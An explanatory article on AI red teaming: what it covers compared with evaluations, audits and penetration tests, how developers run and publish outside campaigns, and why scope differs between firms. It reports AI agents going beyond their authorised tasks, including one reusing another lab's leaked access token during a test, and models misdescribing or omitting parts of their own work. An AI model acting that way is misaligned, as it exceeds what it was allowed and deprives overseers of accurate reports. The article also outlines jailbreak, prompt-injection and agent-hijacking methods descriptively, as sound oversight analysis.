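# The scope of AI red teaming and the limits of partial security assessments

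## What red teaming, audits and security assessments are

AI red teaming means attacking an AI model, or a system that contains one, to find its weaknesses. Companies that develop large language models do this before releasing a model and often afterwards, using their own employees, outside specialists and other models that write the attacks. They publish some of the results in a system card, a report on a released model's tests and known risks.

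Most people who depend on these results took no part in the tests. A deployer, meaning an organisation that uses a developer's model in its own product or work, may read in a system card that outside experts tested the model but that their work was not comprehensive. The deployer learns very little from this until it finds out what kind of test the experts ran, what they ran it on, and what they left out. "Tested" can refer to quite different activities. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists three forms of outside assessment: independent evaluations, in which an outside group applies its own methods to a capability such as cyberattack; reviews of the company's methodology; and probing by subject-matter experts, who try the model on tasks from their field and record their judgements in a survey. The company treats red teaming as a separate activity,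 an effort to stress-test specific safeguards.

### The model, its safeguards and the product

After its initial training on a very large body of text, a language model continues whatever text it receives, even a request for bomb-making instructions. Developers therefore add safety tuning, which is further training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and follow its developer's rules. This makes refusal more likely, but no separate line of code forbids an answer, and an adversarial prompt, known as a jailbreak, can still get the model to comply, so developers report refusal as a rate. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a refusal rate of 91.5% for its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

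The safeguards around the model are classifiers that block inputs or outputs, checks on accounts, and monitoring. The product includes the model, the safeguards and everything the deployer adds, such as written instructions, documents, connections to other software and the staff who handle complaints.

A test result applies only to the version or part of a system that the testers attacked, and a single document can report results for several. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports jailbreak tests of the model alone, which OpenAI ran without its production safeguards and notes measure only one layer of its protection. Gray Swan, a company that builds red-teaming tools, attacked a version with safeguards switched on. It used 1,810 curated cases of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a file or web page to hijack the model. Gray Swan estimated an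 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI also measured unwanted outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases, in simulated office work. GPT-5.6 Sol produced them at an overall rate of 18.8%. When OpenAI gave the same model a written policy on when to stop and ask the user for confirmation, the rate fell to 8.0%. Nobody had retrained the model; the change lay in the instructions around it, which are part of the product. (For Astra the same policy made little difference, 3.4% against 3.0%.)

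Testers sometimes remove protections on purpose. OpenAI (2026) explains that some outside cyber evaluations use lowered safeguards to measure underlying capability, so they do not show how the public version ordinarily behaves. The experts OpenAI invited to try biological scenarios for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 likewise used a "helpful-only" model, one trained to answer any request, including harmful ones. They could learn how much dangerous help the model was able to give, but not how reliably the released version refuses to give it.

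### What each kind of test asks

Suppose a furniture retailer puts a customer-service chatbot on its website. A developer supplied the model, and the retailer wrote the instructions, connected the chatbot to its order database and allowed it to issue refunds of up to £100. Five kinds of examination might apply to this product, each used to answer a different question.

| Practice | Question it answers | On the retailer's chatbot | What comes out |
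|---|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | How can someone who is trying make it fail? | Testers pose as customers and try to talk it into an undeserved refund, an insult or another customer's address | Failures, with the messages that caused them |
| Evaluation | How often does it fail on fixed tasks under a fixed scoring rule? | Testers send 1,000 prepared refund requests and count the wrong decisions | A measurement |
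| Penetration test | Can an attacker get past the security features, and how far? | Testers try to reach the order database, through the chatbot or any other opening | A route in, or a record of failed attempts |
| Audit | Do claims or practices meet stated criteria? | An independent firm checks whether the retailer deletes chat logs after 30 days, as its privacy notice promises | A finding for or against each criterion |
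| Full security assessment | How well does every layer inside a declared boundary stand up to declared threats? | Assessors work through the whole product, from the model to the refund procedure, and list what they left out | A judgement on each layer, with the exclusions |

Some of this vocabulary comes from computer security and long predates language models. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a security assessment as the process of determining how effectively a computer, network, procedure, person or other object meets specific security objectives. It names three methods. Testing compares what the object does under specified conditions with what it should do. Examination means inspecting documents, settings and logs, and interviewing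 means talking to the people involved. For the retailer, that would mean sending the chatbot messages, reading the refund tool's configuration, and asking the support staff what they do when the chatbot hands over an angry customer.

A penetration test falls under the first method. The assessors mimic real attacks to get around a system's security features, mostly looking for combinations of weaknesses that together give more access than any one alone. For example, an attacker might get the chatbot to reveal a stranger's order number, then enter it on another page of the site that shows the delivery address for any order number. Someone who checked only the chatbot might rate its flaw as minor.

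The NIST guide has no glossary entry for "red team" or "audit". The closest thing it describes to a red-team exercise is covert testing, which assessors carry out with senior management's permission but without the technical staff's knowledge. Scarfone and colleagues write that covert testing is meant to examine the damage an adversary could do, so it does not test every control or identify every vulnerability. Testers normally get in through the most basic weaknesses and often stop at an agreed point. Similarly, a tester who gets an undeserved refund from the chatbot with a third message has found a problem the retailer needs to fix, but has not yet learned anything about the address book.

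Red teaming and evaluation differ mainly in whether the attacker can adapt. *Reality Check* (2025), a paper on how to study AI's effects in actual use, contrasts red teaming with static benchmarks because red teaming can simulate real-world usage. In practice, prompts from red teaming can later be used as an evaluation. OpenAI's static jailbreak test for Astra, for example, is a fixed set of prompts that attacker models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI points out that the earlier models do worse on these prompts, but that is to be expected because the prompts were aimed at them.

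An audit needs criteria set in advance and auditors who are independent of whoever made the claims. A red team needs neither. It may work for the developer, and its most useful findings are often failures for which nobody had thought to write a criterion. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) cites an older warning by Wood and Duggan that red teaming "is not an audit", and that people who mistake it for one may share less about possible vulnerabilities. That seems right, since people who expect to be judged have a reason to keep quiet.

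Some outside work does not fit neatly into one category. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI retrained it adversarially to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it. OpenAI then asked outside assessors to review the method and results, because few organisations outside the major laboratories could have repeated the experiments. The assessors checked someone else's evidence, as auditors do, but they produced recommendations, some of which OpenAI adopted, rather than a verdict against set criteria.

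### What "full" can mean

One might object that every assessment is incomplete, so a developer reveals nothing by admitting that a test was not comprehensive. The NIST guide gives this objection some support. Scarfone and colleagues write that testing does not provide a comprehensive evaluation of an organisation's security, and that its scope is often narrow because resources, especially time, are limited, while attackers can take as long as they need. The problem is worse for the retailer's chatbot, because customers can type an effectively unlimited number of different messages into it and no team will ever try them all.

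This is a good argument against treating any assessment as proof of security, but it does not make all assessments equally partial. "Full" can sensibly describe an assessment's coverage when the assessors declare a boundary and a threat model (which attackers and harms they are considering), examine every layer inside the boundary, and state each exclusion. The retailer's assessors might declare that they will consider hostile customers and malicious text in uploaded documents, but not dishonest employees. They could do all of that competently and still miss a flaw, but the retailer would know where they had looked and found nothing, and where they had not looked. The retailer could not learn this from a bare statement that the work was "not comprehensive".

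A weakness of this definition is that a tester could limit the declared scope to the model's answers to polite questions in English, examine those thoroughly and call the assessment full. "Full" therefore means only that the tester covered the declared scope, and a deployer has to compare that scope with its own product.

Coverage also depends on method, since spending more hours on one technique does not make up for omitting another. Scarfone and colleagues hold that no single technique gives a complete picture, and that testing is less likely than examination to find weaknesses in policy and configuration. For example, if the retailer's refund tool held a password that opens the entire order database, testers typing messages into the chat window could miss it for weeks, while someone reading the tool's settings might find it in a morning.

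### From war games to language models

The practice of appointing someone to argue or fight the enemy's side is centuries old in both warfare and religion. According to Feffer and colleagues, the term "red team" dates from the 1960s at the latest, when the US military called the team that modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour "red" and the team representing the United States "blue". Computer security adopted the idea, using red teams to simulate an adversary's attacks so that defenders can find out which defences work. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), few people in AI without a military or security background knew the expression when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022; less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time. The meaning also widened. Practitioners interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) described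 a strong emphasis on catching harmful content in advance, which is not always the priority for red teams working on other kinds of system, and one compared the work to moderation done early. Such content can be harmful without any security breach, as when a chatbot insults a customer. Sinha, Grimes and Lucassen (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, still regard AI red teaming as a specialised branch of cybersecurity red teaming that must deal with new kinds of failure and with bugs that developers often cannot patch.

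By 2024 the term "red teaming" had reached public policy, and the US executive order on AI then in force mentioned it eight times. Feffer and colleagues examined what the term meant in practice. They compared six published exercises: Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on Gopher, two by Anthropic on early versions of Claude, and the DEF CON event. They also classified 104 research papers and read the public comments on red teaming submitted to NIST.

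They found no agreed practice. The exercises and papers diverged in five respects:

- **Purpose.** Some teams looked for specific dangers, such as risks to national security. More of them looked for "harmful" behaviour in general.
- **Artifact.** Teams worked on different models at different stages. Most reached the model through the ordinary programming interface, while some experts received versions without safety guardrails.
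- **Threat model.** Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with risks whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 only with risks that people broadly agree on, such as leaks of private data. Assumptions about the attacker's resources varied as well.
- **Setting.** Crowdworkers and event visitors had roughly 30 to 50 minutes per task. Two of the exercises with experts ran for six or seven months before release.
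- **Outcomes.** Half of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour. All six turned up problems, and none led to a decision to withhold the model.

These differences affected what the teams found. Crowdworkers short of time kept returning to the kinds of harm that were easy to produce, so harder ones may have gone untested.

The study is best known for its charge of "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them much. Feffer and colleagues level this charge only at the presentation of red teaming as an answer to every possible risk. They say that each exercise revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, and they call such tests necessary but perhaps insufficient. They also concede that companies may do a good deal that they never publish, and that their six cases, found through reports and news stories,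 are not a representative sample.

Feffer and colleagues' evidence describes practice in 2024 and earlier, and system cards have since grown much longer. Their criticism of method has held up better. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) cites a more recent comparison with cybersecurity, which still found AI red teaming fragmented, without standard methods, and concentrated on jailbreak prompts with little threat modelling. For a deployer, Feffer and colleagues' most practical proposal is that reports should identify the significant risk areas a team knowingly did not probe, so that readers can judge whether the harms it did investigate are the ones that matter for their own use.

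## How developers organise internal and external red teaming

Before outside testers start work on a new model, its developer has usually decided which risks to look for and which version of the model they will see. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest public account of these choices. In the paper, a campaign is an external test of a particular model, system or issue, with its own defined scope. Because OpenAI staff wrote the paper about their own employer's practice, it is better evidence of how OpenAI plans campaigns than of how well they work.

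### One campaign, step by step

Developers begin with threat modelling, in which staff ask what could go wrong in each area they might test, who would be harmed and who or what would cause the harm. They draw on early test results, problems with previous models and the uses they expect. OpenAI prioritised natural sciences, cybersecurity and autonomous or power-seeking behaviour for GPT-4, but gave more weight to misleading images and bias for DALL-E 3, which generates images. Outside testers may later refine or widen the list of areas, but staff generally make the first decisions because they know how the model was built and see the early results. Those results can also lead developers to expand testing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded its safety tests of Astra in August 2026 after internal evaluations left it unable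 to rule out "critical" cyber capabilities.

A company's testing priorities determine whom it recruits. A test of laboratory safety needs scientists, while a test of election misinformation needs people who know the politics and languages of the relevant regions. For o1, a family of models with improved reasoning, OpenAI focused external red teaming on jailbreaks, real-world attack planning, natural science and AI research (*Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, 2024).

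Staff then choose which version of the model to test, and each option has a drawback. An early version without safety tuning can reveal dangerous abilities while there is still time to act on them, but it is awkward to use, may not show everything the finished model can do, and provides little evidence of how the released model will refuse requests. A version with some or all of its safeguards lets testers attack those safeguards. Only the released product has every safeguard in place, including the systems that detect and ban abusive accounts, but by then the public is already using it. Some campaigns therefore cover several versions. In a survey answer published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI reported that outside assessors of its o3 model received both early checkpoints (versions saved during development) and the final launch candidates.

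Testers also need instructions and access to the model. OpenAI may let them try whatever they like in an exploratory campaign, but in a more structured one it specifies the topics, threat model and reporting format. The interface also affects what they try. An API lets them send many prompts automatically, while the consumer product shows them what a customer would see. Ahmad and colleagues note that a chat window encourages exploration, whereas a data-labelling screen steers people towards set tasks.

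Test instructions have become harder to write now that models can act on their own. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, told AI agents to break into a simulated network. The prompt named the networks they could attack and several systems they could not. The institute also gave the agents live internet access but did not tell them what they could do with it. GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with outside providers and reused an access token that another laboratory's agent had left publicly visible. UK AISI identified the missing instruction as a possible contributing cause of this behaviour. In August, OpenAI announced a review of how it agrees scope, internet access and lowered safeguards with outside testers.

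Testers may write the attacks themselves, use other models to generate them, or write a first batch and have a model produce more. OpenAI asks each tester to record the prompt, the response, the type of problem and a severity rating with reasons.

Staff then check whether an existing company policy covers each example and whether the response breaks it. If no policy applies, they must decide whether to write one or to change what they want the model to do. For example, testers found that GPT-4o, which can hold spoken conversations, sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's own voice. This might help a fraudster, and it was also a product fault because OpenAI wanted the assistant to keep to its preset voice. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that outside testers and the company may disagree about what is acceptable. In such cases the company makes the final decision, since it writes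 the policies.

Some findings lead to repairs before release. Testers of DALL-E 2 got round its defences against sexual images with "visual synonyms", descriptions of harmless things that look like the forbidden ones, and OpenAI strengthened the defences before deploying the system. The white paper's list of key steps has no separate step for checking whether a repair worked, but a later project included such a check. From May to August 2025, UK AISI attacked prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI attacked again. The teams met about once a week. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) mentions more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some of which led to product fixes and others to changes in policy enforcement or further training of classifiers.

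By the end of that period, an attack that worked across the whole system required sophisticated techniques, and UK AISI set off many warnings while developing it. OpenAI infers that its monitoring would probably catch and ban a real attacker who tried the same thing. This prediction was untested, because UK AISI worked with the banning system switched off.

Retesting also needs to cover regressions, which are faults that a change introduces elsewhere. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that companies document and justify their repairs, and that an independent body then retest the system, including for regressions, in the settings where people use it.

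Finally, the developer can turn findings into automated evaluations. Open-ended testing of DALL-E 3 had exposed gaps around misinformation, sexual content and self-harm. For selected topics, OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts like the testers'. A GPT-4 classifier then checked whether the language model that passes requests to DALL-E 3 refused the forbidden ones or rewrote them adequately. OpenAI can rerun such a test on each new version with little effort, but it can still go wrong. In September 2026, OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's published scores on HealthBench, a set of health tests, because of a misconfiguration (OpenAI, 2026).

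### The limits OpenAI admits, and what has changed since

Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in this process. Results go out of date as the system changes. Campaigns take a lot of time and money, which smaller organisations may not have. Testers can suffer from spending their days thinking like attackers and reading harmful material, and a jailbreak they discover may help criminals if it leaks. Outside experts who see a model early can gain an unfair advantage in their own research or business. As models improve, fewer people know enough to judge whether an answer is dangerous. They also conclude that red teaming needs "externally specified thresholds" and some form of accountability for the risks it uncovers, neither of which a developer can supply by running a better campaign.

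OpenAI's more recent guidance mostly concerns how to test models that use tools and work through long tasks. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) stresses the harness, the software that gives a model tools, keeps track of its progress and lets it retry failed steps. For example, UK AISI's experts found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5, then used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to build a harness that carried the jailbreak from one turn to the next. With this harness, they obtained prohibited cyber content across the malicious requests that OpenAI had supplied. Testers typing one message at a time might have reported a much milder problem.

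OpenAI now asks outside evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models through Codex. It recommends that their reports state the claim under test, the version, the harness, the budget and the checks for misleading results. This is far more information than the 2024 paper requested in testers' notes. However, the guidance is for evaluations in general and does not require OpenAI to give outsiders access to any particular layer.

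### Who does the work

Developers' own staff run most of the tests that developers report. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards to the people who ran them and found that 68% were internal. Staff can start early, know how the system works and may handle confidential information that the company cannot disclose. They may also share the company's blind spots, which is one reason to bring in outside testers.

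Contracted specialists have skills and methods that a developer may lack. METR measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, and Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model hides what it is doing. Irregular, a security firm, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used software, including one that would let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system. It solved none of the 15 hardest challenges. Testers without Irregular's background would have struggled to set these tasks or recognise what the model had found.

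An expert network offers a wider range of knowledge but less of each expert's time. In 2023, OpenAI invited chemists, lawyers, child-safety specialists, economists and people from many other fields to apply to its Red Teaming Network. The company chose members for each project, paid them for their time and had them sign non-disclosure agreements. It said that as little as five hours a year would be valuable. That might be enough for a lawyer to notice that a model invents court cases, but it leaves little time to develop an elaborate attack.

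Automated attackers produce many attacks, but OpenAI found that these tended to be either known tricks or new ones that did not work. Its 2024 method therefore trained an attacking model with rewards both for succeeding and for differing from its earlier attempts, though people still have to decide what counts as success.

Bug bounties, which pay members of the public for reporting flaws, reach people a developer would not have thought to recruit. OpenAI (2025) lists public bounties for cybersecurity vulnerabilities among its forms of external testing. *FLARE-AI* (2026) argues more generally that independent testing involves a wider range of people and allows a quick response when a problem emerges. But bounty hunters usually work on products the public can already use, so their reports usually come too late to stop a bad release.

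Government institutes bring national-security expertise. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses and acts on a user's behalf. Its team first thought attackers could not exploit them, but then combined them with a hijacking attack on the agent that worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. A conventional security tester might have stopped when the vulnerabilities looked harmless, as might a jailbreak specialist who did not know the underlying software.

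### What outside assessors add

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of firms that build the most capable models, divides third-party assessment into three functions by what each adds to the developer's own work.

*Confirmation* means checking that work. Assessors may rerun the developer's tests, check whether those tests measure what they are meant to, or examine the reasoning that leads from the results to the conclusion that a model is safe. They might find, for instance, that a test of bioweapons ability mainly measures general knowledge of microbiology. Outsiders did this kind of assessment for gpt-oss when they reviewed OpenAI's retraining experiments. The Frontier Model Forum notes that reviewing a test's design will not catch errors that appear only when someone runs it, and that documents describe how a system's makers intended it to work, which may differ from how it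 performs under stress.

*Robustness* means checking whether the developer's conclusions hold under different methods. This includes external red teaming and open-ended evaluations that assessors design themselves. A conclusion deserves more confidence if several groups reach it using different methods. The Forum concedes that the results depend heavily on the testers' skill, and that the most dangerous attacks may be found only after release, when many more people are trying.

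*Supplementation* means lending the developer expertise or extra staff. A biosecurity specialist might help staff design a test that the company then runs as part of its internal assessment. This can greatly improve the assessment, but it doesn't make it independent. A system card that credits "external experts" could mean any of the three functions, so a deployer needs to find out whether those experts checked the company's conclusions or helped to produce them.

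### Where the developer decides alone

In a commissioned campaign, the developer normally sets the initial priorities, picks the testers and decides which version to test and when. External testers have the most freedom during the test, when they choose their attacks. Even then, the developer may supply the material, as OpenAI did with the malicious requests for GPT-5.5. After the test, the developer decides which findings count as violations of its rules, which of them to fix and whether the result is good enough for release.

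A developer can also change its own requirements. In April 2025, OpenAI revised the framework it uses to judge severe risks, which it could do without an outsider's consent. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, complained that the new version no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, meaning models that have had further training for a particular purpose (Fortune, 2025). Other experts praised the revision for its clearer risk categories.

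Developers often control publication too. OpenAI has released excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors. The contracts require assessors to submit publications for written approval, and treat anything they learn from an unreleased model as confidential. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that payment never depends on the result. METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have all published reports after such a review, but readers cannot tell how many reports a developer did not approve.

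Developers sometimes give up control over what outside assessors publish. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites METR's Frontier Risk Report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied non-public information and let METR publish without their approval. The report still lacked some supporting context, and METR did not mark each omission. The same paper warns about exit clauses, which let a developer keep adverse findings from the public and disclose only that a review took place.

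### What happens to the findings

A developer may fix a fault quietly, publicise the fix, accept the risk or do nothing. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, November 2026), Stephen Casper and three co-authors tried to establish how often companies respond publicly. They collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026, which contained 1,120 distinct findings about leading models. They classified 211 of these findings as adverse, meaning that they concerned an identifiable model or developer and might amount to a credible safety hazard under developers' own frameworks.

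Of the findings, 179 met the team's preset criteria for significant risk. The team found no public record of a specific and proportionate company response to 154 of these (86%). A response counted only if the company documented a particular measure, such as a model change, a new safeguard or an access restriction, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. Governments did little to compensate. The team documented some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

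The 86% may include dangers that companies addressed, because a company that fixed a flaw without announcing it, or announced the fix without crediting the finder, would count as not having responded. The sample also covers only published reports, many of them presumably unconnected with any campaign a developer had commissioned. OpenAI's repair of ChatGPT Agent, with CAISI named as the finder, shows that a public, attributed response is possible. The figure does show that people outside a company usually cannot tell whether it acted. A deployer may therefore read about a serious flaw in a model it uses and have no way to learn whether the flaw is still there. Casper and his co-authors recommend formal procedures for response, repair and follow-up, modelled on the oversight of industries such as food, drugs and transport.

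Test results sometimes stop a release. All six exercises that Feffer and colleagues compared in 2024 found problems, but none led a developer to withhold its model. On 28 September 2026, however, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal testing had found the model more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests the model inaccurately described what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking with the user.

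The same model had become less prone to leaving work unfinished. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that it is difficult to keep an agent within its permitted limits while still letting it push through obstacles. A company deploying a refund chatbot would face the same difficulty, because the chatbot must work through complications to be useful but is dangerous if it finds its own way round a missing approval.

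This case shows that a developer's own tests can lead it to hold back an important product. It is weaker evidence for the influence of outside red teaming, because the decision was reportedly due to internal tests, and no outside body set the standard that the model failed. Jain said that the model had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, but the original report did not identify those evaluations, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* points out.

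On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). Infobae reports from its system card that the new model more often left out the obstacles it had met when describing its work, and that in early tests it resisted attempts to bypass its rules less well than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI adjusted the limits on what the model refuses and said it was investigating the omissions. It had held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because that model reported inaccurately to users. GPT-6.2 may well have done better overall, but outsiders cannot check whether it met the same standard without the names and scores of the two evaluations that GPT-6.1 failed.

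## Why the scope of red teaming differs between developers

Two developers can plan their red teaming campaigns with equal care and still test different things, because they serve different customers, worry about different dangers and have different amounts of money and time. Developers often describe what they tested in some detail but seldom explain why they left something out.

### OpenAI and Anthropic compared

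OpenAI and Anthropic both released flagship models in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model offered with two levels of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos has looser restrictions on biology and cybersecurity, and only vetted customers get direct access to it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes the versions that followed in November, and the blogger thezvi comments on Anthropic's tests of them in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) separately describes the risks from its models.

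The table compares this work with OpenAI's on GPT-6 Astra. "Not stated" means OpenAI gives no information on the point, though it may have done the work.

| | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic: Claude Fable and Mythos, 5.1 and 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Domains include | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement, alignment (whether the model acts as its developer intends), harmful requests, users under 18, health, factual errors | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, automated AI research, alignment, harmful requests, user wellbeing, bias |
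| Internal work includes | Automated attackers, fixed tests, simulated office work, replays of employees' coding tasks | A suite of cyber tests; for 5.2, more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox |
| Outside testers | UK AISI, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan; also four private red-teaming organisations, names not stated | METR for 5.1; UK AISI, Frontier Design and METR for 5.2 |
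| Access and time | Apollo: a near-final version for three days. SecureBio: versions with and without safeguards, time not stated. The four private organisations: a testing interface with feedback on what blocked each attack, time not stated | METR: an early version of the model behind 5.2 |
| Publication | A system card, without exploit details or the full internal report on safeguards | System cards and a risk report, which has a section on redactions |

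The names of outside testers are a poor guide to how much they did. UK AISI, for example, could not complete its tests of how well monitoring works when Astra acts as an agent. For the Claude 5.2 models, METR received a version stronger at AI research than the released one, according to thezvi. If the stronger version could not do something dangerous, the weaker one probably can't either. But METR's work, like tests of any early version, would reveal much less about the released version's refusals.

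### What twelve companies have promised

A system card describes tests that a developer has already run, while a safety framework sets out in advance which catastrophic risks the developer will look for and how it will respond to them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies that had promised at a 2024 international AI summit in Seoul to publish one.

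The team, led by researchers at SaferAI, scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% if it did not mention a subject, 50% if it covered the subject in moderate detail but with important gaps, and 100% if its treatment was exemplary. Firm promises scored higher than statements that a company "may consider" something. One researcher scored three of the four areas and another scored the fourth. Two more then checked all 780 scores for consistency.

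| Developer | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing and evaluating risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Alibaba and DeepSeek | No framework | – | – | – | – |

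Alibaba and DeepSeek, two Chinese developers of open-weight models, had neither signed the Seoul commitments nor published a framework. They therefore have no score, rather than a score of zero, and readers cannot infer anything from this about the tests they run.

All twelve companies scored 10% or less for committing to look for new kinds of risk, for instance through open-ended red teaming. Amazon and the Emirati company G42 mention that red teaming might reveal such risks, but neither describes a process for finding them. All twelve also scored 10% or less for using red teams' findings to revise their accounts of how a catastrophe might happen.

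Under the scoring, a company that does little evaluation of its own can still earn full marks on some criteria by commissioning strong outside evaluations, and it also gets credit for promising third-party audits. Stelling and colleagues note that they cannot tell from a framework whether the auditors would be competent or independent. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% for involving internal auditors.

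These scores are for written promises, and practice can be better or worse. Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in 2022, but the team gave no credit for work that appears only in research papers. xAI, by contrast, released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. The ranking also depends on which evidence assessors count. Meta is one point ahead of Google DeepMind here, but AI Lab Watch, which looks at a wider range of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. G42's third-place score of 24% calls for caution because SaferAI helped write its framework, and Anthropic's score is for a version of its framework that it replaced in February 2026.

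### Products and customers

Some differences in scope follow from what a company sells. Many people ask ChatGPT about their health, and some of its users are teenagers, so OpenAI tests how Astra handles health questions and how it responds to teenagers. The tests for users under 18 cover six subjects, including eating disorders and emotional reliance on the model, and OpenAI runs them with its protections for young users switched on. A company that sold only a programming tool to banks would have much less reason to run these tests.

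OpenAI also builds tests from difficult conversations that people have had with its earlier models. These tests reflect real use, but only the uses that OpenAI's customers have already found. A retailer that connects the model to a refund tool may be using it in a way that rarely appears in those conversations.

The scope of testing can depend on who the customers are, even for a single model. Fable and Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model, but Fable has classifiers that block tasks such as penetration testing and most biology research. Anthropic therefore has to check how often Fable blocks legitimate work as well as how easily an attacker can bypass its safeguards. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks in early testing than with Fable 5.1. This figure would be of no use to a vetted laboratory working with Mythos, which has different restrictions.

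### Danger thresholds

A developer's safety framework usually sets capability levels at which the developer must take extra precautions. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. It reaches "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole process without human intervention. OpenAI used four tests of troubleshooting laboratory work for "High" and four tests of predicting biological experiments for "Critical".

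These thresholds can determine which tests a model undergoes. OpenAI did not require the Critical biology tests for GPT-6 Luna, a smaller and cheaper model, because Luna had scored below the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on every test for High. When OpenAI suspected that Astra might reach Critical in cybersecurity, however, it ran additional evaluations and concluded that the model did. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations relevant to a threshold from "additional informational assessments".

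The scope of testing also depends on how a developer groups dangers. OpenAI puts biological and chemical threats in one category but focuses its testing on biology, which it considers potentially more severe, and uses those results as indicators for the whole category. The category's "High" rating may therefore not reflect equally thorough tests of chemistry, which matters to a deployer that serves chemical manufacturers.

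Frameworks cover different dangers. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies monitor two to four areas. Only Google DeepMind covered all four that the team looked for: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and automated machine-learning research. Cohere, which builds models for businesses, excluded radiological and nuclear risks and the risk of models acting or copying themselves autonomously. It argued that the methods for studying whether such capabilities would arise and cause harm were immature.

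This is good evidence that thresholds influence testing, but companies write their own thresholds. xAI's draft framework included specific thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those for cybersecurity. The final framework, published the following month, omitted the specific thresholds. The timing does not establish why xAI removed them, but it shows that a company can change a standard at about the time its model would fail it.

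### Open weights

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds. OpenAI keeps Astra's weights on its own servers and can tighten the safeguards around the model after release. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without those safeguards or train it further until it stops refusing requests, and the developer cannot recall the downloaded copies.

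When attackers can retrain a model, the developer's red team needs to find out how much harm the model could do after someone deliberately trains it to cause harm. A jailbreak test shows how the released version responds to clever prompts, but an attacker who can retrain the model has less need of a jailbreak, because retraining can permanently remove the refusals.

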